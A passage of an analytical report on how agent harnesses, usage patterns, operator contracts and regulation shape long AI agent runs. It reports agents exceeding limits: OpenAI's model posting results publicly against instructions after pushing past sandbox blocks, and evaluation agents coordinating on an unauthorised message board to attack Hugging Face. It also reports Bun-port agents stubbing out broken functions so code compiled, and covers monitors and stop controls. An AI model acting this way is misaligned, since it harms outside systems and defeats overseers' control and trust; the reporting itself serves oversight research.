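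This is consistent with newer models depending less on their native harness, but two models are too few to show a trend. The two models may also differ in how OpenAI trained them and in the kind of tool descriptions they handle well.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the Prime Agent claim

The largest gains from changing the harness are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which the agent has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Vaughan explains in *Prime Agent's RLM Harness* that the scoring squares this ratio, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would earn about a quarter of the credit. Repeating a forgotten experiment can therefore lower the score substantially, even if the agent eventually wins.

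*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context-management features. The foundation reported both scores on the same day and treats the lower one as the fair basis for comparing models.

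Better context management added 37.2 points with the same model, which is good evidence that the task needed more than Astra's weights. The result also fits the product claim, because OpenAI designed the features that made the difference. But the experiment covers only one model, so it can't show whether those features would help Claude as much. It also doesn't compare them with a strong outside harness.

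Outside developers have reported equally large gains. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness from the company Prime Intellect and its academic collaborators. The harness gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout a run, so it can keep data there and load only what it needs into its context. The model can also start subagents from its own code and save notes and reusable programs. Prime Intellect argues in its launch announcement, also titled *Prime Agent*, that fixed tools and compaction make current models work around their harness instead of benefiting from it.

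Karten and colleagues write that Prime Agent raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. The two figures come from different sets of games. Vaughan repeats the claim and attributes the difference to the harness because both figures are for Claude Opus 5.

The 95.5% comes from the public demonstration games, as Agentpedia's guide to the harness notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also labels outside developers' ARC-AGI-3 entries "Public Demo". The 30% matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize verified for Opus 5 in July 2026 on semi-private games, which it keeps from the public. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation also used semi-private games to score earlier models. Developers can study the public games and adjust a harness until it handles them well, but they can't do that with the semi-private ones.

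Karten and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. They ran Claude Code and Codex with matched prompts and settings, but the scores were lower than the published ones, so they used the published figures instead. They describe those figures inconsistently, in one place as official ARC results and in another as the developers' own reports on the public set.

The 95.5% is the best run, but the median run in the scorecard that Agentpedia examined was 95.24%, so choosing a lucky run doesn't explain the high score. Other outside harnesses have reached similar results. Strands Agents reports 99.95% with Opus 5 in its own harness and cites a score of 100% for the same model in NVIDIA's, which NVIDIA describes as performance on the public set. Since different harnesses reached almost the same score with the same model, no single company's design seems necessary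 for a score this high.

The public games were not trivial either. In June 2026, before the foundation published its test of Opus 5, an entry by Karten and colleagues scored only 20.5% on them. It used Continual Harness, a system for revising notes and programs, which later became part of Prime Agent. Both the model and the rest of the harness may have contributed to the improvement since then.

No one has published the necessary control, a run of Opus 5 in the Standard harness on the public games. If Opus 5 scored about 30% there too, the claim of a 65-point gain from the harness would be sound. If it scored 70%, most of the apparent gain would come from the change of games. Without that score, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that outside operators can build harnesses in which Opus 5 plays the public games nearly as efficiently as the scoring allows.

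### How many runs needed compaction

Most of these experiments are weak tests of whether a harness helps agents run longer, because their tasks fit in one context window. They mainly compare how harnesses describe tools, return errors and handle interruptions. An advantage of the developer's own harness that appears only after the first compaction would barely affect the scores.

Li and colleagues give the clearest count of how often a harness compresses the context. When Kimi K3 worked in openJiuwen, the harness did so in only one of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, which allowed eight hours per task, and in one of 120 tasks on TUA-Bench. In the Terminal-Bench case, it reduced about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The agent failed that task even though the summary kept the measured scores, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume.

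Claude's results support the same conclusion. OpenHands was Claude's best harness on Terminal-Bench 4, even though it ran with a million-token window and no compaction. It could hardly have come first if most tasks had overflowed that window. Codex had a 272,000-token window and would have had to compact sooner, but Li and colleagues don't report how often it did.

Arjmandi's runs were shorter, with median times of about 5 to 10 minutes for completed runs in the four main pairings. For Opus 4.8, dividing median input tokens by median tool calls gives a rough average prompt length of 23,000 tokens in the native harness and 28,000 in the neutral one. These estimates are too low if the model often made several tool calls at once, but even prompts several times as long would fit in a context window like the one Codex used. The configurations listed in *EverydayBench* also averaged a few minutes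 per task.

In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window in 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction. Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact automatically, each lost at most one run to overflow. But compaction rescued few runs, since the model also failed most of the 11 tasks in the other harnesses. Over two runs, it solved 17 and 18 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 19 and 20 in Claude Code.

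Managing the context matters more when the window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two settings of one harness and finds that the choice affects success on coding tasks. The first setting gives the model the full conversation. The second shortens old tool results as the window fills and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. Liu and Han note that the second setting nearly doubled a small model's score in a window of 20,000 tokens. Because that setting combines two changes, the gain may not all come from shortening old tool results.

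METR's comparison is more relevant because its tasks include much longer work. However, METR's note doesn't give the number of compactions, and readers can't tell from token budgets in the millions how often an agent filled its context window. If a budget counts the whole prompt at each call, an agent that adds 4,000 tokens per step has used about 5 million by step 50, when its context holds only 200,000.

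Karten and colleagues provide some evidence from nine long-context benchmarks. With Opus 5, Prime Agent scored higher than Claude Code on six of the nine, with an average lead of about 2 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored higher than Codex on six, with an average lead of about 1 point. However, the benchmarks use different measures and the results have no error bars. With GLM-5.2, Prime Agent scored higher than Pi on eight, with an average lead of about 10 points.

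The smaller leads over the native harnesses are consistent with models having learned to work well in those harnesses. But GLM-5.2 is a different model and Pi is a simpler harness than Claude Code or Codex, so joint training isn't the only possible explanation.

Some experiments last for days. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Vaughan (2026) describes one that kept the model fixed and put an outer loop around an existing coding harness. The outer loop plans the work, has the inner harness carry it out, and then verifies the result independently. The largest relative gain was 82.86%, equivalent to a rise from 35% to 64%. Repeated rounds also give the agent more computation, which may account for part of the gain.

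Karten and colleagues ran another multi-day comparison, in which agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 each worked in Prime Agent and in one other harness, which was the developer's own tool where one existed. One run in Prime Agent lasted 85.5 hours. The harness changed how the models worked. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. But the harness had little effect on the final results compared with the variation between runs. With only two or three runs per harness, a moderate advantage for either harness would have been hard to detect.

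## Records of how long agents run and in whose harness

In most benchmarks, an agent works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit. In ordinary use, the agent stops to ask questions and people interrupt it, so usage records also reflect how long people are willing to let an agent work. Anthropic has published the most detailed usage records, but they cover Claude Code much better than they cover other companies' harnesses.

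### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

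Almost all the growth in turn length was in the longest 1% of turns. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled over a period of months, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. A 45-minute turn is 60 times as long as the median. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If the longest 0.1% of turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would contain one.

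The 99.9th percentile can also move without anyone changing how they work. Suppose a product doubles its users, and the new users take as many turns as the existing ones but never a long one. The 99.9th percentile then falls to what used to be the 99.8th. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that this growth was one cause, and that another was people going back to work after the holidays and giving Claude more tightly defined tasks than they had in their hobby projects.

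The rise in late 2025 was gradual, without jumps when new models were released. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the tool, tried harder tasks and benefited from product improvements. The chart shows a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over a week but could not turn it into a three-month climb. However, a new model could have a slow effect if people took weeks to learn how much they could delegate to it.

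Latent Space instead interprets the end of the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Anthropic published the study on 18 February, so the rebound is based on less than two weeks of data.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of what an agent can do alone, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and subagents working in parallel also shorten a turn. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the model and the product both changed during those months.

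### The user's part in a long run

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which breaks up the work. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from checking every step to intervening when something looked wrong.

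Claude's training can also shorten a turn. Anthropic trains it to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A model better at detecting its own uncertainty might therefore stop sooner and still do better on long tasks.

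The later Anthropic study, published in June 2026, counted actions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message set off about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. A message from a novice in the subject typically led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert to about 12.

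Much of that gap comes from other differences between novices and experts, such as the kind of work they do. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. This suggests that a user who knows the problem well gets a longer run from the same model and product. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, so users who wrote careful instructions for a long job may have looked more expert because of those instructions.

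Both studies leave out unattended runs, such as a job that a script starts overnight. Anthropic says this use is a substantial share of the total. The longest runs in Claude Code are therefore probably longer than the 45-minute figure suggests.

Anthropic has no comparable figures for outside harnesses because it can't reliably tell which requests to its API belong to the same session. It instead analysed 998,481 separate tool calls. Almost half were for software engineering, and at most 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These data show that outside operators run agents on a large scale, but they don't show how long the runs last, so nobody can use them to tell whether runs lengthened faster in Claude Code than elsewhere.

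The 24-hour runs that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max don't fill the gap, since they weren't customers' work.

### Eleven days on Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much longer project, in which Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code itself runs on Bun. The account therefore comes from an Anthropic employee and describes the company's own model working in its own harness on its own software.

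Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The Rust rewrite began on 3 May 2026, and Sumner merged it on 14 May, after it had passed Bun's full test suite on all six platforms. He used about 50 "dynamic workflows", a Claude Code feature that divides a queue of tasks among separate copies of Claude. For each task, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each.

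The project lasted 11 days, but no single agent ran that long. Together the agents wrote 690 million tokens, about 690 times what a million-token context window can hold. The project could last so long because the workflows split it into small pieces and kept its state in files, such as the code, a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and lists of errors still to fix.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the code took about two days, and none of the translated code worked. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600, apparently a slip.) The workflows grouped these errors by file and divided them among 64 copies of Claude, then moved on to failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files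 had dropped from 972 to 23.

The model translated the code and found subtle mistakes in it. A copy of the model reviewing the code found that part of it would free the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted it. For much of the work, Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an advantage over operators who had to wait for the release. At first he didn't expect the attempt to succeed, but he changed his mind when most of the tests began to pass.

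The product kept up to 64 copies working and gave each reviewer a separate context, so the reviewer saw the changes but not the author's reasons for them. Without this feature, Sumner writes, "I would've had to write my own harness to pull this off." His remark implies that Claude Code saved him a lot of engineering and that he thought an engineer could have built a substitute.

Sumner made the main decisions himself, including to translate everything at once and keep Bun's existing design. He spent about three hours working out the translation guide with Claude, then tried the process on three files before the other 1,445. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to undo one another's work with version-control commands, and he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, copies told to get the code to compile replaced broken functions with empty ones. He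 added a rule telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and had Claude change the workflows when he found a fault. With 64 copies of Claude at work, a bad instruction could produce the same mistake in hundreds of files, and correcting the instruction could prevent it in all of them.

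Bun's tests were at least as important. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for the Zig and Rust versions, and a full run on one Linux system made almost 1.4 million checks. Every workflow could therefore measure its progress without Sumner's help. Few projects start with a complete working design and such thorough tests of whether a copy matches it, so the port is weaker evidence of how long agents could work on something new.

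The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this. By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port introduced and the tests had missed, all since fixed. The new version is also in wide use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

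The port shows that the combination worked, but not how much each part contributed. Anthropic could test this by giving an older model the same workflows, or by giving Fable 5 the same tests and a simple loop. Sumner's description of the staffing as "one engineer" is also approximate, since Anthropic credits "his team" on the page for a talk about the project.

### Long runs in other companies' harnesses

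A few months earlier, when it was still an independent company, Cursor had divided a large project among agents in a similar way, with some planning tasks and others carrying them out. In January 2026, it reported that the agents had worked for close to a week on building a web browser and had written over a million lines of code. They ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in Cursor's own harness, so an outside company had kept a closed model working for days without using the developer's product. However, Cursor chose the demonstration, and neither the running time nor the number of lines measures the browser's quality.

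The payments company Stripe runs internal coding agents, called minions, in a modified version of the open-source harness Goose. In February 2026, Stripe reported that the agents produced more than 1,000 merged code changes a week, which people reviewed but did not write. Stripe therefore uses its own harness heavily, but the figure isn't evidence of long runs, because the changes could all come from short ones.

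OpenClaw, the open-source harness, extends an agent's work by waking it at regular intervals to check for anything that needs doing, a feature called a heartbeat. This can keep an agent active for weeks even if each run lasts only a minute. Anthropic's sample of API calls includes a group of system checks during "heartbeat checks", which Claude rated 8 out of 10 for autonomy. Anthropic doesn't say which harnesses made those calls, but the calls show that operators were using Claude in this way.

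### A loop that Anthropic adopted

One technique for longer runs clearly started outside the developers. In July 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described "Ralph", which in its simplest form is a one-line script that gives a coding agent the same prompt again each time it stops. Each pass starts with an empty context, so the agent has to read the files to find out what earlier passes did. The script corrects a model's tendency to stop too early without needing access to the model's weights.

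By the end of 2025, Anthropic had released a Claude Code plugin called Ralph Wiggum. When Claude tries to stop, the plugin blocks it and sends the prompt again, until Claude writes a specified phrase or reaches the maximum number of passes. Unlike Huntley's script, the plugin continues in the same session, so the context keeps growing and may need compaction. The /goal command described earlier uses a more elaborate check.

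Anthropic almost certainly got the idea from the outside script, since the two share a name, and its first-party plugin followed in less than half a year. A feature in a developer's product can therefore lengthen runs even if someone else invented it. Operators who know of a useful technique may also be able to use it months before customers who rely only on the product.

### Open code and closed subscriptions

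Outside operators can copy the harness in Codex. OpenAI publishes the command-line tool's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change it and sell the result. The licence doesn't cover OpenAI's models or the servers that run them, so a company that copies the harness may still depend on OpenAI for GPT.

Anthropic now owns Bun, which creates a milder dependence in the other direction. Sumner notes that OpenCode, an open-source competitor to Claude Code, runs on Bun. Bun is also open source, so OpenCode's developers could maintain their own version if they had to.

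Anthropic has restricted the use of its subscriptions in outside harnesses. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, which for heavy use can be far cheaper than paying the API price for each token. In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses, including OpenCode, that used these subscriptions by presenting themselves as Claude Code. In April, it stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in OpenClaw. Users affected by either change could still pay for Claude by the token.

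Price matters more the longer an agent runs. Someone who wants Claude to run all night may choose Claude Code because the subscription covers the usage, even if another harness would work as well. The popularity of first-party harnesses is therefore weak evidence that models perform better in them.

### OpenAI, Cursor and the November deadline

OpenAI went further with Cursor and planned to end its contract to supply the company with models. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November and said Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

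OpenAI said its reason was that it was not confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

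The cutoff would have removed OpenAI's models from Cursor's own service. Developers could still have used them in Cursor by connecting their own API accounts and paying standard prices, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), but this would have been less convenient, while Codex kept the models built in. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (September 2026) argued that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and would push models and harnesses closer together.

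OpenAI extended the arrangement on 12 November instead of cutting off access, and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra.

The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the companies haven't said what those protections are. The companies also haven't disclosed the financial terms, The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI hasn't explained why it reversed its plan.

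The reversal weakens IDC's prediction, since a large outside harness ended the year with OpenAI's strongest models. But for three months, the people running it couldn't know whether they would keep access to GPT, however good their software was. The episode is better evidence about the operator claim than about the other two, because OpenAI's leverage came from a contract and did not depend on whether its models work best in Codex.

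### When an operator trains its own model

Cursor is also no longer only an outside operator, since it trains its own Composer models. In June 2026, SpaceX said it had spent several months training another model jointly with Cursor (Fortune, 2026). The model was intended for release in both Cursor and Grok Build, which was then a separate product.

Grok Build is therefore a first-party harness when it runs a model that SpaceX trained and an outside harness when it runs GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have wanted protections on outputs partly because a company that records how another developer's model works through long tasks could use those trajectories to train its own. The public terms don't confirm this, but any operator that also trains models has an incentive to train on such trajectories.

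The two roles also complicate the usage figures. When a customer switches from Astra to Composer inside Grok Build, the work goes from a model in an outside operator's harness to a native pairing, though the harness stays the same. A count of each tool's users would not show the switch, and Anthropic's records would not include it because neither model is Claude.

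## Incident reports and rules on who can limit a long run

OpenAI had leverage over Cursor because it controlled the supply of GPT models. Withdrawing a model stops every run at once, but companies can also limit individual runs through the model's training, the developer's API, a first-party harness or an outside operator's own code.

### Four places for a limit

| Place | What a limit there can count | Who can change it |
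|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing exactly, but it affects how readily the model stops or asks for help | The developer, or anyone able to retrain an open-weight model |
| Developer's API | Tokens, requests and spending per account | The developer |
| First-party harness | Steps, tokens, clock time, subagents, compactions | The developer, and the user where the harness has a setting for it |
| Outside operator's code | The same quantities as a first-party harness | The operator |

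A developer can reward a model for stopping when the work is done, but the weights contain no clock or step counter, so exact limits have to come from other software.

An API handles individual requests rather than whole runs, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. A million tokens in an hour might come from one agent working throughout or from a thousand people each asking a question. A cap low enough to stop the agent would also cut off the thousand people. Hosted services such as Managed Agents are an exception, because there the developer runs the loop and can count its steps.

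In a first-party harness, users can change the defaults the developer sets. Claude Code has no default cap on turns, but users can set one. In Codex, OpenAI lets users turn on network access for individual projects and choose which sites the agent may reach.

Whether a limit is set in time, steps or tokens matters once an agent can start subagents. A one-hour limit on ten agents working in parallel allows ten hours of work. A cap of 100 steps on the main agent doesn't restrict its subagents unless the harness counts their steps too. A shared token budget comes closer to limiting the total work.

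The context window used to limit the length of a run too. Now each compaction makes room for more steps, so the window only determines how often the harness compacts. A run has to end only when it reaches a cap on compactions, steps, tokens or time.

A cap in one operator's code applies only to that operator. If a firm stops its agents after 200 steps, another firm can still call the same model from a different loop with a different cap, or none. A developer that wants a limit to apply to all its customers has to set it through training or the API. It can't rely on the API for an open-weight model, because other people can run the model on their own machines.

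### OpenAI's pause on a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described how the company had paused and later restored its staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but the new model often kept trying. In one case it published results on a public site, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service.

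The earlier models' tendency to give up had therefore acted as an unintended limit. A more persistent model removed that limit without any change to an operator's settings.

OpenAI had trained the model, employed its users and controlled access to it, so it could stop all use without anyone else's agreement. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, because a series of acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if they decide the alarm was false.

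OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low in severity, but it gave no rates. An outside operator could build a similar monitor, since its own harness records the trajectory, but couldn't retrain a closed model to remember instructions.

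### The July Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a security incident on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and said so publicly the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents came from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the test would measure what the models could do.

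*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

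The harness was OpenAI's evaluation setup, not the Codex product or a customer's software. It lacked protections that OpenAI uses in production, including screening of dangerous requests, a system prompt with instructions to stay within bounds and, in Codex, an optional second model that reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the production Codex harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%.

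This is a large effect of the harness on behaviour, though the developer measured it and changed the prompt at the same time. An outside operator that doesn't use Codex would have to supply its own prompt and reviewer.

OpenAI also set the token budgets, some of which were far larger than those in its products. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. Tighter budgets would probably have reduced participation, but the group could still have continued past any one agent's limit, because messages remained after the agent that wrote them had stopped and later agents could build on them.

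The sequence of events shows who could stop the activity and when they did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an earlier run of the same test. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, makes changes and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end at the same time. METR doesn't know why. |
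| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access to its systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the active tests and blocks new ones. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but couldn't end their runs. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any point, including two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who saw the early signs didn't recognise how serious they were. OpenAI has since connected automated monitors to staff who can end an experiment. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responded.

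The incident only partly supports Shaket's argument that enforcement belongs outside the model. OpenAI had network controls outside the model, but flaws in the surrounding software let the agents get around them.

In both cases the developer was also the operator, so neither shows how well outside operators control their agents. The public also depends on developers for the details. Hugging Face revealed the break-in, but OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible and decided what outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records it examined came from 7 July or later.

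OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that, apart from removals noted in the report, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

An outside operator whose agent failed in a similar way might never publish an account, so two disclosures by one developer can't show how often operators' agents fail or whether they fail more often than the developer's own.

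### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

An outside operator might access a closed model through its API and build a harness with persistent memory and subagents. The harness lets the agent work for much longer without changing the model's weights. The legal question is whether the operator has taken on any of the developer's duties.

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that provide or use AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Commission's rough test is whether the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

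The provider of such a model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Commission can place other models in this category based on criteria that include their autonomy and the tools they can use.

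In the example, the developer keeps all of these duties. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the company that builds the model into a system is responsible for the system. The Commission treats agents the same way in its published answers, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with some form of interface, which can make it an AI system. On that reading, the operator's memory and subagents are part of the system.

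The operator's duties then depend mainly on what the agent is used for. Since August 2026, companies that provide or use certain systems have had to meet transparency requirements, and the Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Neither set of duties has a threshold for how long an agent runs or how many subagents it starts.

How the Act applies to agents may still change. In April 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covered agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, was still assessing the new risks. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

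### When an operator becomes a model provider

An operator that changes the model itself can become a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the compute used to train the original model:

C_modification / C_original > 1/3.

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the operator would need to use more than 10²⁵ to meet the definition. Adding memory and subagents uses no training compute, so the operator remains outside it. An operator that retrained the model with 10²⁴ operations would still fall short, at one-thirtieth of the original compute.

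An operator above the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, however, the operator takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any later training by the developer, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's life. A developer that trains a released model to compact its context therefore remains responsible for the result, however little compute it uses. An outside firm that did the same training on an open-weight model could fall below the threshold and so not become its provider.

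Training compute is a poor measure of what a harness adds. GPT-6 Astra scored 37.2 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness and the same weights, a change that would count as zero under this test. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

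The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and mentions agents as one use of general-purpose models. The AI Office could therefore press a developer to change its model or API, but the developer couldn't edit a step limit in an outside operator's code.

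The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers harnesses more directly. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should test them in conditions that match their expected use, including equivalent "scaffolding" and tools. They should consider the products they plan to put the model in and any ways they know others use similar models.

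If operators commonly add memory and subagents, the developer should test the model with both. But it can't reproduce a private harness it knows nothing about, and the Code doesn't require the operator to test anything.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also assigns responsibility according to who trained the model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train one. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

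An operator that adds memory and subagents to a model hasn't trained one, so it isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It is less clear whether a firm that retrains another company's open-weight model qualifies. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and the law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for separating small changes from large ones.

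SB 53 covers some of what happens inside a developer. Large frontier developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. These reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not directly to the public.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses largely the same definitions as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The operator in the example is not a developer under either law, so neither requires it to cap its agent's steps, running time or subagents, or to tell the state if a cap fails.
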